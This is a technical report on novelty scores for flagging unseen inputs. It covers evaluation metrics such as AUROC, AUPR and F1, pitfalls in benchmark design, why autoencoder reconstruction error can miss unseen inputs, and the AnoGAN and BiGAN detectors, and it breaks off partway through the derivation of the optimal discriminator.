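# Novelty scores for flagging unseen inputs: BiGAN losses, autoencoder reconstruction error and random-network prediction error

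## What a novelty score is and how it is tested

A novelty score is a number that a program computes for each input to a machine-learning model. It should be low for inputs like those the model trained on and high for any others, such as an animal missing from the training photographs, a network connection unlike ordinary traffic, or a scratched part on a production line. Researchers call the task of detecting these unfamiliar inputs anomaly detection, outlier detection or out-of-distribution detection, and many call the number an anomaly score.

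Neural networks can be used to compute a novelty score in several ways. An autoencoder reconstructs its input through a bottleneck, and the reconstruction error can serve as the score. A bidirectional generative adversarial network (BiGAN) yields scores from its generator and discriminator. In random network distillation (RND), one network learns to predict the output of another whose random weights stay fixed, and the prediction error is the score.

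In this report, seen data are the inputs a detector was trained on, plus held-out inputs from the same source. An unseen input comes from a source, class or situation absent from the training data.

### Why a trained model fails silently

An ordinary classifier has no output for an input that belongs to none of its known classes. Its last layer outputs probabilities over those classes, and these always sum to one, so a network trained only on cats and dogs must divide the probability between cat and dog even when the picture shows an aeroplane. An even split would at least indicate doubt. In *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019), Ahmed and Courville describe a worse case, silent failure, in which the network puts an unknown object into a known category with its usual confidence, perhaps because the two share a texture, and nothing signals the mistake. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already warned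 in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) that the top probability alone is a misleading guide to confidence.

The cause is that classifier training rewards only features that help separate the training classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small image network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by how far the network's internal features for them lay from those for the training classes. This was barely better than guessing (an AUROC of 0.537, on a scale explained below, where guessing gives 0.5), because telling cats from vehicles doesn't require the features that tell cats from dogs. Larger models had the same problem. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, scores based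 on the classifier's confidence accepted on average over 60% of unseen images as familiar, at a threshold that accepted 95% of seen ones.

Li and colleagues also tried showing the model some examples of unseen inputs during training. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then recognised bottles and cans as "other", but failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. Examples of one kind of unseen input help with that kind and similar kinds. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) add in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* that labelled anomalies are often unavailable, and rarely representative where they exist.

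The usual approach is to train only on seen data and treat departures from it as suspect. Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as any point x where p(x), the probability density of normal data, is at or below some small threshold. Any quantity that rises as p(x) falls, such as −log p(x), can therefore serve as a novelty score. Autoencoders, BiGANs and random-network predictors each provide a substitute for this density instead of computing it.

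Even the exact density of the seen data can be an imperfect novelty score, as a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues shows. Seen values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unseen values follow an equally wide one centred on 2. A model that fits the seen data perfectly gives −2 and +2 the same score, although −2 almost certainly belongs to the seen data and +2 quite possibly does not. Moving the model's centre towards minus infinity would make it fit the seen data as badly as possible, but it would improve detection because higher values would then always get higher scores. A good fit to the seen data therefore doesn't guarantee good detection, and only tests on unseen inputs can show how well a score works.

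### The networks behind the scores

An **encoder** is a network that turns an input into a short list of numbers. For example, it might reduce the 784 pixel values of a 28 by 28 handwritten digit to a few dozen numbers.

The short list is the **latent code**. It has to summarise the input in far fewer numbers, and training determines what those numbers mean.

A **decoder** runs the other way. It takes a latent code and outputs something with the size and shape of an original input.

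An **autoencoder** consists of an encoder, which turns the input into a code, and a decoder, which reconstructs the input from that code. Training adjusts both so that the output matches the input as closely as possible, usually by minimizing the sum of squared differences between their values. Because the code is shorter than the input, the autoencoder cannot simply copy the data and has to use regularities in it.

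The encoder of a **variational autoencoder** (VAE) outputs a mean and a spread for each entry of the code, and the decoder receives a random draw from the distribution they define. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty, the KL divergence, which measures how much the distribution of the codes differs from a standard bell curve and is zero when they match. The penalty pulls the codes towards that bell curve, so random draws from it decode into new, realistic examples.

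A **generator** turns random latent codes into synthetic inputs. It never receives a real input to copy; its training signal comes from the discriminator.

A **discriminator** estimates the probability that an input is real rather than produced by the generator. The two networks, which together form a generative adversarial network (GAN), train in alternation. The discriminator learns to separate real inputs from synthetic ones, and the generator learns to raise the discriminator's output on synthetic inputs. *A Survey on GANs for Anomaly Detection* (Di Mattia, Galeone and colleagues, 2019) describes the BiGAN, which adds an encoder that learns to invert the generator. The BiGAN's discriminator takes an input paired with a code.

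### From a score to an alarm

A detector needs a threshold, and it flags every input whose novelty score is at or above it. It can err by flagging a seen input (a false alarm) or by passing an unseen one (a miss). For example, if four seen inputs have scores 1, 2, 3 and 5 and four unseen inputs have scores 4, 6, 7 and 8, no threshold classifies all eight correctly. A threshold of 4 catches every unseen input but raises one false alarm, while a threshold of 6 raises no false alarms but misses one unseen input.

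Whether false alarms or misses matter more depends on the application. Ruff and colleagues contrast a fraud office, whose analysts can investigate only so many cases a day, with a card company that freezes accounts automatically, so that each false alarm angers a customer. The false-alarm rate can be controlled using only seen data. If 95% of held-out seen inputs score below the threshold, about 5% of future inputs of the same kind will score above it, provided the source does not drift. The miss rate can be measured only once unseen inputs are available.

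### AUROC, precision-recall area and F1

Most papers evaluate how well a score ranks inputs, without choosing a threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of unseen inputs flagged against the share of seen inputs flagged at every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. This area equals the probability that the score ranks a random unseen input as more novel than a random seen input. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) uses that probability as its definition of detection performance.

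The eight inputs above make 4 × 4 = 16 such pairs. The unseen scores 6, 7 and 8 are each higher than all four seen scores, which gives 12 correct pairs. The unseen score 4 is higher than 1, 2 and 3 but lower than 5, which gives 3 more. In total, 15 of the 16 pairs are correct, or 0.94.

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Values well below 0.5 also occur, and they mean that the detector tends to give unseen inputs lower novelty scores than seen ones. When Ruff and colleagues tested detectors on distorted handwritten digits, kernel density estimation, a classical smoothing method, scored 0.05 on digits that differed only in scale, which means it ranked 95 of every 100 pairs backwards.

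The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR, usually computed as average precision) measures how well a detector avoids false alarms as it flags more of the unseen inputs. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are unseen, and recall is the share of unseen inputs that the detector flags. In the ranking of the eight inputs, precision is 1 at the scores 8, 7 and 6, and 4/5 at the unseen 4, so average precision is 0.95. If the test set held ten copies of each seen input, AUROC would not change, since 150 of 160 pairs would be in order, the same share as before. Average precision would drop to 0.82, because ten false alarms would come before the last unseen input.

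AUPR is easy to misread because it depends on the share of unseen inputs in the test set. Random guessing earns an AUPR equal to that share. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, give the example of a common test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Only one class counts as normal, so 9,000 of the 10,000 test images are unseen and random guessing scores 0.90.

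F1 needs a threshold. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts unseen inputs caught, FP false alarms and FN misses. Many papers set the threshold so that the share of the test set flagged equals the true share of unseen inputs. False alarms and misses are then equal in number, so precision, recall and F1 are equal too, as Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021) note in *Anomaly Detection*. In the small example, flagging the top four inputs catches three unseen ones and gives an F1 of 0.75.

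Fourure and colleagues also showed how much F1 can change when the detector stays the same. They used a one-class support vector machine, a classical method that draws a boundary around the seen data, on the KDD set of network connection records, and changed only the test procedure.

| Procedure | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of records set aside for testing; threshold from the training part | 0.102 | 0.736 |
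| Anomalies from the training part moved into the test set; threshold from the test set | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| The same, with 5% of records set aside | 0.940 | 0.735 |
| The same, with the threshold that gives the best F1 | 0.971 | 0.737 |

Most of the rise in F1 comes from putting a larger share of anomalies in the test set. F1 scores from two papers are comparable only if both papers split the data the same way and used the same rule to set the threshold, and Fourure and colleagues found that many papers do not state these details.

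They advise reporting AUROC alone. Ahmed and Courville instead report only average precision, because AUROC makes a detector look better than it is when unseen inputs are rare. For example, given a million seen inputs and a hundred unseen ones, a detector that flags all the unseen inputs and 1% of the seen ones has an AUROC of at least 0.99, yet it raises ten thousand false alarms alongside a hundred real ones. Ruff and colleagues suggest reporting both measures when neither type of error clearly matters more, and according to *Bounded AUKS* (2026) the choice of measure remains in dispute. AUROC is safer for comparing one test with another, while AUPR is more informative about a particular deployment, provided the share of unseen inputs is reported with it. Neither measures how far apart the two groups of scores are, which is one reason to use KL divergence instead.

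### Where the unseen inputs come from

In a one-class test, the detector trains only on data labelled normal and must then separate normal data from other data. Researchers usually build such a test from an existing labelled dataset, using one of two methods that differ a good deal in difficulty.

One way to test a novelty score is to treat one class as normal and all others as unseen, for example by training on pictures of horses and testing on horses mixed with ships, frogs and trucks. The seen data are narrow and the unseen inputs differ from them in many respects, so even a crude score may do well. Ahmed and Courville discourage this design, arguing that practical one-class problems mostly involve subtle variations of the same object, such as a flaw in a part, and seldom a mix of unrelated objects.

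The other way is to hold one class out and train on the rest. Di Mattia and colleagues did this with handwritten digits and with pictures of clothing, treating each of the ten classes in turn as the unseen one. The detector has to accept nine quite different kinds of input as normal and reject a tenth that has the same format and background and often the same strokes. Ahmed and Courville recommend this design, with each class held out in turn, because a single fixed split may happen to suit one method.

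Other experiments take the unseen inputs from a different dataset. This is convenient, but the test is often far too easy because two datasets differ in colour balance, cropping and compression as well as in content. Ahmed and Courville tested a deliberately trivial model of CIFAR-10 that describes only the colour values of single pixels and ignores shape. Its average precision was between 97% and 99.8% on four of five standard tests that used other datasets, and 58% on the fifth, which consisted largely of flat, uniform patches. On the version of CIFAR-10 with held-out classes, the same model scored 11%, where guessing gives about 10%. A high score against another dataset may therefore reflect little more than differences in colour statistics.

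Datasets used as a source of unseen inputs can also contain the kinds of object the detector trained on. TinyImageNet, often used as the unseen source for CIFAR-10, includes dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are also CIFAR-10 classes. Careful benchmarks now remove such images. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) follows a protocol that removes overlapping images and excludes a further 1,305 because they show the same kinds of object as the seen data.

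The most important feature of a test is how close the unseen inputs are to the seen data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) separates "far" samples, which are very easy to detect, from "near" ones, which lie by the boundary of the training set and are easily mistaken for members of it. A near-seen input is an unseen input that closely resembles seen data, such as a dog breed missing from a training set of other breeds. OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, divides its unseen datasets into near and far sets. With CIFAR-10 as seen data, *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) lists CIFAR-100 (other everyday objects in the same format) among the near sets and handwritten digits and house numbers among the far ones.

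The gap persists in recent detectors. The method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which builds on a large model of images and text, separates CIFAR-10 from handwritten digits with an AUROC of 1.00 and from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.92. At a threshold that accepts 95% of seen images, it still accepts 37% of the CIFAR-100 images.

Closeness also depends on what one measures. Ruff and colleagues point out that a dog whose fur matches a certain cat's can be nearer to that cat, pixel by pixel, than other cats are. A score that compares pixels will tend not to flag the dog and may flag an unusual cat. When Ahmed and Courville held out one of six kinds of spider, using a classifier's confidence to detect it gave an average precision of 21%, compared with about 17% for guessing.

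A fourth design treats novelty as a matter of degree. The experimenter trains the detector on many examples of a common class and a few of a rare one, then repeats the training with more and more rare examples, scoring held-out members of the rare class each time. A sound score starts high and falls as the rare examples accumulate. This design suits cases where a kind of input seen twice should score differently from one seen a thousand times, and it exposes scores that drop to nothing after a few examples or never drop. But a falling average does not show how many individual rare inputs would score below a threshold and be missed, and a high starting score is easy to achieve if the two classes look very different.

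### Settings chosen with the answers in view

Every detector has settings that the experimenter must choose, such as the length of the latent code, the number of layers, the weight of each term in the score, and when to stop training. If the experimenter picks the settings that best separate seen from unseen inputs in the test set, the detector has benefited from the test labels, even though its training data contained only seen inputs.

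In *Are generative deep models for novelty detection truly better?*, Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2018) tested how much choosing settings on the test labels affects the results. They compared neural detectors with older methods on 35 datasets of non-image measurements. The detectors included a GAN whose generator also learns to match the discriminator's internal activations, and the nearest-neighbour method, which scores an input by its average distance to the closest training examples. With settings chosen on the test labels, the GAN had a mean AUROC of 0.95 and nearest neighbours had 0.90. When the experimenters could check labels only for the 1% or 5% of training inputs with the highest scores, the GAN fell to between 0.80 and 0.85, while nearest neighbours stayed at 0.88 to 0.89. The GAN had up to 450 combinations of settings to try on each dataset and nearest neighbours had five, so choosing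 the best run on the test labels favoured the GAN.

The practice is common, and some papers are open about it. Di Mattia and colleagues state that they report the best results from all their runs. *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (2026) reports F1 at a threshold found by a label-guided search, and warns that this search is impossible without labels. Such results indicate how well a score could perform with ideal settings. A user who only has examples of seen inputs should expect worse results, possibly much worse for methods with many settings.

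## Reconstruction error: autoencoders that copy digits they never saw

The case for reconstruction error as a novelty score depends on the autoencoder's narrow code. If the code has room only for the regularities of the seen data, the autoencoder should make a poor copy of an unseen input that doesn't share them. Most papers use the mean squared error, which averages the squared differences between input and copy.

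*Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?* (2022) summarizes the common view that an autoencoder without a narrow code will learn the identity function, which returns every input unchanged, so the error will be near zero for familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. In *Compact Surjective Encoding Autoencoder for Unsupervised Novelty Detection*, Park, Jung and Teoh (2020) describe the aim as a code so condensed that it can represent only the seen data.

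*Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (Cai, Chen and Cheng, 2024) treats an abnormal scan as a healthy scan plus a lesion. An ideal autoencoder trained on healthy scans would return the healthy version, so subtracting its output from the original would leave only the lesion, both detecting and locating it. A textbook, *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), applies reconstruction error to galaxy images of 64 by 64 pixels. The median error was 0.0012 and the largest was about ten times that. In the worst cases, the autoencoder blurred or missed faint sources. *Statistical Inference for Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection after Representation Learning-based Domain Adaptation* (2025) counts the method among the most common in research and industry, and flags the 5% of inputs with the highest errors.

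Training an autoencoder lowers its reconstruction error on seen data but does nothing to raise the error on unseen inputs, so high error on unseen inputs isn't guaranteed. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a test suite for detectors in reinforcement learning, includes an autoencoder but warns that an expressive one can sometimes copy unseen inputs with low error. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) worked out when this happens, starting with a case simple enough for a proof.

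### Zero error at any distance

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which a dataset varies most. It encodes an input as its coordinates along those directions, and decodes by converting the coordinates back into a point in the input space. If the columns of a matrix V are those directions, written as perpendicular unit vectors, then an input row vector x has the code xV and the copy xVVᵀ.

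For any code c, the autoencoder copies the input a = cVᵀ as cVᵀVVᵀ. Since VᵀV is the identity matrix, this copy equals a, so the error is zero. Because c can be any size, one can move along the chosen directions as far as one likes from every training point and the error will stay at zero.

Suppose the training data lie on the line x = y, between (−3, −3) and (3, 3), and PCA encodes each point as a single number, its position along that line. The point (2, 3) lies just off the line, and its copy is the nearest point on it, (2.5, 2.5). Both coordinates are off by 0.5, so the mean squared error is 0.25. The point (100, 100) is more than thirty times as far from the origin as any training point, but it lies on the line, so its copy is (100, 100) and its score is 0. Reconstruction error here depends only on a point's distance from the line.

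A linear autoencoder, one whose layers only multiply and add, has the same flaw. At its best fit it finds the same directions as PCA, a result Bouman and Heskes take from Baldi and Hornik (1989). The encoder may stretch or mix the code, but the decoder undoes this, so the copies are identical to PCA's. Several linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, and constant offsets only account for the data's mean. Much of this was known by 1988, when Bourlard and Kamp published an analysis that Bouman and Heskes build on.

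### Networks that bend

Practical autoencoders are non-linear. Most use ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. For data on the diagonal, the simplest ReLU autoencoder can have an offset that keeps its unit active for every training point. The unit then stays active further out, so (100, 100) again scores 0.

Bouman and Heskes's intuition for larger ReLU networks is that only a few units are active past the edge of the data, and moving further out switches no others on or off. The network therefore behaves there like a single linear map, which can have its own directions of low error. In their experiments, they trained small networks (layers of 2, 5, 1, 5 and 2 units) on clusters of 100 points in the plane. With a single cluster, near-perfect copying extended well outside the data in one direction, with lower errors than in much of the area the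 data occupied. In the opposite direction, the encoder and decoder no longer matched exactly, though errors stayed low in places. Points along a noisy parabola gave the same result, even with a deeper network.

Sigmoid units level off for large positive and negative inputs, so the output cannot keep growing and the autoencoder copies distant points poorly. With one cluster of training data, the region of low error ended about where the data did. With two clusters, the units responsible for one overlapped with those for the other, and points in a strip between the clusters had lower errors than many training points, although none had a lower error than every training point. Deep sigmoid networks are also hard to train, which is why image autoencoders mostly use ReLU and keep a sigmoid for the last layer.

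### Building a digit that scores better than any real one

Bouman and Heskes then trained an image autoencoder on only the digits 4, 5 and 7 from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The encoder and decoder each had two layers, and the code was two numbers, so each code can be plotted as a point on a plane. They decoded each point on a grid into an image, sent that image back through the autoencoder, and recorded the reconstruction error.

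At the code (−4.2, −5.2), away from the codes of the training digits, the decoder produced a shape that shares some features with the training digits but is none of them. Its score was 0.014, while the lowest score for a training digit was 8.47. Any threshold low enough to flag the shape would flag every training digit too. In a second model, trained on the digits 0 and 1, the code (0.535, −0.353), where the two classes meet, decoded into a blend of a 0 and a 1. The blend scored 0.022, while the lowest score for a training digit was 1.61.

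The errors of 8.47 and 1.61 cannot be means over pixels, which is how Bouman and Heskes define the error. The pixels and the network's outputs both lie between 0 and 1, so their mean squared error cannot exceed 1. The two figures are most likely sums over the 784 pixels, which would make the means about 0.011 and 0.002. The scores of the constructed shapes are probably sums too, because the maps mark errors under 0.1 as near-perfect, and almost any recognisable copy of a digit has a mean error below that. If those scores were means, the comparison would reverse, since a mean of 0.014 corresponds to a sum of about 11, which is more than 8.47. Bouman's doctoral thesis, *Rethinking Anomaly Detection* (2025), gives the same figures without comment.

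The comparison also somewhat favors the constructed shapes, because they are the decoder's own output. Real handwriting has quirks that two numbers cannot encode, so even a well-copied 7 has some error left over. The experiment shows that anyone who has the model can easily find inputs that evade the score, but not how often such inputs occur without being constructed.

Bouman and Heskes advise users to run this search on their own models before relying on them. A grid is impractical when the code is long, so they suggest using gradient descent to adjust a starting code step by step towards an input that is both strange and well copied. A person has to check the results, because low error outside the training data is sometimes correct. In the 0-and-1 model, one such area decoded into a steeply slanted 1, which is unusual but legitimate.

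Whether the failure occurred also depended on which digits counted as normal and on the random seed that set the initial weights. In some runs, a region of low error vanished after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. A user who has only normal digits cannot tell a good run from a bad one by its training error.

### How often real inputs slip through

Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, rebuilt the autoencoder for 4, 5 and 7 and tested it on the seven digits it had never seen. The AUROC was 0.866, well above chance on real handwriting, but detection varied widely between digits. In a later version of the model, with a longer code and a second autoencoder nested inside the first, they set a threshold on reconstruction error that about 3% of held-out seen digits exceeded. This threshold caught 95% of the 0s,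 97% of the 2s and 88% of the 8s, but only 12% of the 1s and 10% of the 9s. A 1 is most of a 7, and a 9 is close to both a 4 and a 7. The autoencoder copied these near-seen inputs almost as if it had trained on them.

An autoencoder did worse on particle-physics data in *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025), by the CMS Collaboration, which runs one of the detectors at the Large Hadron Collider. The collaboration simulated jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, and described each by eight measurements. It trained the autoencoder on jets from top-quark events and tested it on "semivisible" jets, hypothetical sprays in which some particles are invisible dark matter. When the error on the top-quark jets reached its minimum, the AUROC was close to 0.5. Cutting the code from six numbers to five, four, three or two made no difference. The AUROC rose early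 in training, then fell as the network got better at copying the top-quark jets.

Some unseen inputs are easier to copy than the seen ones, an effect physicists call complexity bias. Yamaç and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on sharp photographs and tested it on blurred ones. Copy quality, measured in decibels, was 27.6 for the sharp photographs and 37.0 for the most heavily blurred ones, where a higher figure means a closer copy. The blurred photographs therefore got lower novelty scores than the sharp ones, when they should have got higher scores.

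### The dispute over the "identical shortcut"

One popular explanation for this is that the network has learned to copy whatever it receives. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) reports that detection got worse while the training loss kept falling, and attributes this to an "identical shortcut", in which the network passes its input straight to its output.

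Cai and colleagues argue that this explanation is wrong if the code is short enough. Their autoencoder uses one matrix to compress D internal features into a code of d numbers and another to expand the code again. To return every set of features unchanged, the product of the two matrices would have to be the identity matrix. That gives D² equations in 2Dd unknown weights, and they conclude that no solution exists when d is less than D/2. This bound is looser than necessary. The product has rank at most d and the identity has rank D, so the autoencoder can't reproduce every set of features exactly for any d less than D.

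But a network that can't copy every input can still copy some that it shouldn't. The PCA example, which has a one-number code, doesn't copy (2, 3) but gives (100, 100) a score of 0. Bouman and Heskes chose a two-number code for their digits partly to keep the network from learning the identity function, and still found shapes that evaded detection. Cai and colleagues accept that a network with a narrow code can reproduce lesions, and argue that the code should hold only enough information to reconstruct normal scans. They tested this by varying the code length on two sets of chest X-rays (RSNA and VinDr-CXR) and two of brain scans. The table gives the AUROC results.

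| Code length | RSNA | VinDr-CXR | Brain Tumor | BraTS2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

The best code length differs from one kind of scan to another. A code of four numbers suits chest X-rays but is too short for the Brain Tumor scans. With the best length for each dataset, the plain autoencoder matched or beat three more elaborate designs on AUROC. However, Cai and colleagues chose those lengths using the test results, a practice they call undesirable, and kept the other three designs at a length of 16.

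The newer evidence is mixed. A plain autoencoder seems to have learned a real shortcut on the photographs of Yamaç and colleagues. It copied sharp photographs almost perfectly (63.0 decibels) and the most blurred ones nearly as well (62.7). But an autoencoder with a code of two numbers failed on the jets, and *BoRAD* (2026), which still uses the term "identity shortcut", argues that compression alone does not remove shortcuts. A short code is a useful precaution, but it guarantees very little about any particular unseen input.

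### Repairs

One repair, proposed by Denouden and colleagues in 2018, is to add the code's Mahalanobis distance to the reconstruction error. This distance measures how far the code lies from the average training code, in units of the training codes' own spread. It flags the point (100, 100), whose code is about 58 standard deviations from the mean if the seen points are evenly spaced along their stretch of the line. It should help little with the blend of 0 and 1, because the average of two clusters of codes lies between them, about where the blend was found. Bouman and Heskes also conclude from their experiments that distances and densities in the code do not always work.

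Another fix stops unfamiliar codes from reaching the decoder. In *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* (2019), Gong, Liu and colleagues placed a memory of typical codes between encoder and decoder. The encoder's output is used only to look up the few stored codes that match it best. The decoder has to build the copy from those, so the copy of an unseen input should look like seen data. According to Bouman and Heskes, the memory makes the copies much poorer and the network harder to train. When Cai and colleagues tested it with a 16-number code, it raised AUROC from 0.675 to 0.696 on the RSNA X-rays but lowered it from 0.826 to 0.639 on BraTS2021.

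The normalized autoencoder addresses the cause of the problem by changing the training goal. Yoon, Noh and Park, in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (2021), turn the reconstruction error E(x) into a probability density proportional to exp(−E(x)). Since a density must add up to one over all possible inputs, lowering the error on some inputs reduces the density of the others. The PCA example cannot meet this constraint, because its zero error along an endless line makes the total infinite. In practice, training minimises the average error on seen data minus the average error on samples drawn from the model's own density. The program generates these samples by repeatedly moving some starting inputs towards lower error, with a little random noise. Bouman and Heskes ran much the same search by hand, but here it is part of training, which raises the error on any well-copied inputs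 the search finds.

The CMS physicists found this hard to keep stable. In their first attempt, both averages eventually grew without limit. A modified loss prevented that, but detection began to get worse after about 4,000 passes through the data, and neither average reflected this. The Wasserstein distance between the model's samples and the seen jets did change. This distance is roughly the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. The physicists then used it as the training loss. The resulting model separated semivisible jets well across the range they simulated, even when every hidden layer was wider than the eight inputs, so it didn't need a narrow code. However, training can take up to ten times as long as for the normalized autoencoder, and eight inputs is very few compared with the hundreds or thousands of pixels in an image.

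Yamaç and colleagues offer the most recent repair, which they call push and pull. They disturb a seen input slightly and pass it through the autoencoder. One term of the loss pulls the output towards the clean original. The other pushes it away from the disturbed version until the gap reaches a margin that grows with the size of the disturbance. They then tested photographs with several kinds of damage against clean ones, with these AUROCs:

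| Damage | Plain autoencoder | Variational autoencoder | Push and pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Blur | 0.568 | 0.133 | 0.889 |
| Rain | 0.440 | 0.791 | 0.946 |
| Underwater | 0.295 | 0.449 | 0.967 |

The disturbances used in training included artificial blur and noise, so those two rows are a mild test. The gains are also large on rain and underwater effects, which were absent from training. The method helped much less on the digits 4, 5 and 7. Lengthening the code from two numbers to nine raised AUROC from 0.866 to 0.893, and adding push and pull raised it only to 0.897. Adding the nested second autoencoder and two other training techniques brought it to 0.929. The longer code gave the largest gain of any single change, which counts against the idea that a narrower code is safer. On CIFAR-10, with one class as normal, push and pull averaged 0.713, with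 the stopping point chosen on data that included unseen inputs. The method's theoretical guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods that the disturbances reach.

### The same weakness in an encoder and generator

The encoder and generator of a BiGAN form the same loop, from input to code and back. Any input that the pair reproduces exactly therefore has a pixel term of zero, however little it resembles the seen data. This is an inference from the definition, not an experimental result. Such inputs should be easy to make, because the generator's own outputs qualify wherever the encoder correctly inverts the generator. This does little harm for typical codes, since training pushes their outputs to look like seen data, but training does this much less for unusual codes.

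Park and colleagues saw the effect of such codes in a related model that also combines an encoder with adversarial training. They trained its generator on codes whose 100 numbers all lie between −1 and 1. When the seen data were ships, codes from outside that range decoded into images that were fairly close to ships but not proper ones. They therefore train the encoder to keep its codes inside the range, and in their tests it did so for unseen inputs too. They also train the generator to decode every code in the range into something like the seen data. An unseen input should then be reconstructed as something like the seen data, with a large error. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Memory Augmented Generative Adversarial Networks for Anomaly Detection*, pursue the same goal with a memory of stored items. Their training places most codes of seen data within the region that mixtures of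 these items can fill, and leaves codes of abnormal data outside it.

Park and colleagues also compare the discriminator's internal activations for the input and the copy, instead of their pixels. This helps when copies of seen inputs are imperfect but still show the right kind of object. But the difference is still zero for any input that the pair copies exactly, because identical images produce identical activations.

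## The first BiGAN score: handwritten digits and network traffic

An ordinary GAN has no encoder, so it cannot reconstruct an input and measure the error. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*, Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2017) used a search in place of the encoder. Their method, AnoGAN, was to their knowledge the first to use a GAN for novelty detection, and the first BiGAN score reused its formula.

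### A search for every image

Schlegl and colleagues trained a GAN on a million 64 by 64 pixel patches from retinal scans of healthy people. To score a new patch x, their method, AnoGAN, starts from a random code z and generates an image G(z). It then takes 500 gradient descent steps on z to reduce the mismatch between G(z) and x, while the weights of the generator and discriminator stay fixed. The remaining mismatch is the novelty score. The generator should be able to nearly reproduce a healthy patch from some code, but not a patch showing retinal fluid.

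The mismatch has two parts. The first is the sum of the absolute differences between the pixels of x and G(z). The second, called feature matching, is the sum of the absolute differences between the discriminator's internal activations for the two images. AnoGAN weights the first part by 0.9 and the second by 0.1, values that Schlegl and colleagues carried over from experiments on faces.

Schlegl and colleagues tested AnoGAN on 8,192 patches from ten healthy and ten diseased cases, counting a patch as unseen if experts had marked any of its pixels as fluid. The AUROC was 0.89. A version that used the discriminator's final output for G(z) instead of its activations reached 0.88. They attributed the similar results to the pixel differences, which worked well in both versions.

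Two faster alternatives did much worse. The discriminator's output for the patch, which requires no search, had an AUROC of 0.72. This is probably because the discriminator had learned only to tell healthy patches from generated ones, and diseased patches are neither. An adversarial autoencoder, whose encoder makes the search unnecessary, reached 0.73. It tended to adapt too well to anomalous patches, as plain autoencoders do.

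The search is slow, however. Di Mattia and colleagues left AnoGAN out of their experiments because 500 search steps per image would have taken too long.

### Training on pairs

A BiGAN avoids the search by training an encoder, E, that produces a code in a single pass. Donahue, Darrell and Krähenbühl (2016) introduced it under that name in *Adversarial Feature Learning*, and Dumoulin, Belghazi and colleagues (2016) independently developed the same model in *Adversarially Learned Inference*. Both groups wanted codes that would be useful for other tasks, such as classifying images, and were not working on novelty detection.

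An obvious way to get an encoder is to train it on the generator's own outputs, for which the right code is known. Donahue and colleagues object that such an encoder never receives a real image, and that generators almost never match real photographs perfectly. Another way is to train the GAN first and add the encoder afterwards. Dumoulin and colleagues point out that the encoder must then make do with whatever the generator has already learned. A BiGAN therefore trains all three networks together. One round of training goes as follows:

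1. Draw a batch of real inputs x and encode each one, which gives the pairs (x, E(x)).
2. Draw a batch of random codes z and run each through the generator, which gives the pairs (G(z), z).
3. Adjust the discriminator D so that its output moves towards 1 for the encoder's pairs and towards 0 for the generator's.
4. Adjust the encoder and generator so that the discriminator finds the two kinds of pair harder to tell apart.

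The encoder and the generator influence each other only through the discriminator, since neither receives the other's output (codes from the encoder, images from the generator) as input.

In symbols, the discriminator tries to maximise the following quantity, while the encoder and generator try to minimise it:

V = average of log D(x, E(x)) + average of log(1 − D(G(z), z))

If the discriminator outputs 0.9 for every encoder pair and 0.1 for every generator pair, V is 2 × log 0.9, or about −0.21. If it cannot tell them apart and outputs 0.5 for every pair, V is 2 × log 0.5, or about −1.39.

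*Efficient GAN-Based Anomaly Detection* (Zenati, Foo and colleagues, 2018), which turned the BiGAN into a novelty detector, gives the second term as 1 − log D. This must be a slip, because the discriminator could then raise V without limit by pushing its output for generated pairs towards zero.

Both groups that invented the model change step 4 slightly in practice. When the discriminator easily tells the two kinds of pair apart, small changes in the encoder and generator barely affect V, so they get almost no training signal. Swapping the pairs' labels when updating the encoder and generator gives a stronger signal and doesn't change the solution.

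### What the optimum guarantees

Suppose the encoder and generator stay fixed while the discriminator trains to perfection. Let p_E be the density of a particular pair (x, z) among the encoder's pairs and p_G its density among the generator's. That pair contributes p_E log D + p_G log(1 − D) to V. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives p_E / D = p_G / (1 − D), and so the best possible output is

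D* = p_E / (p_E + p_G)

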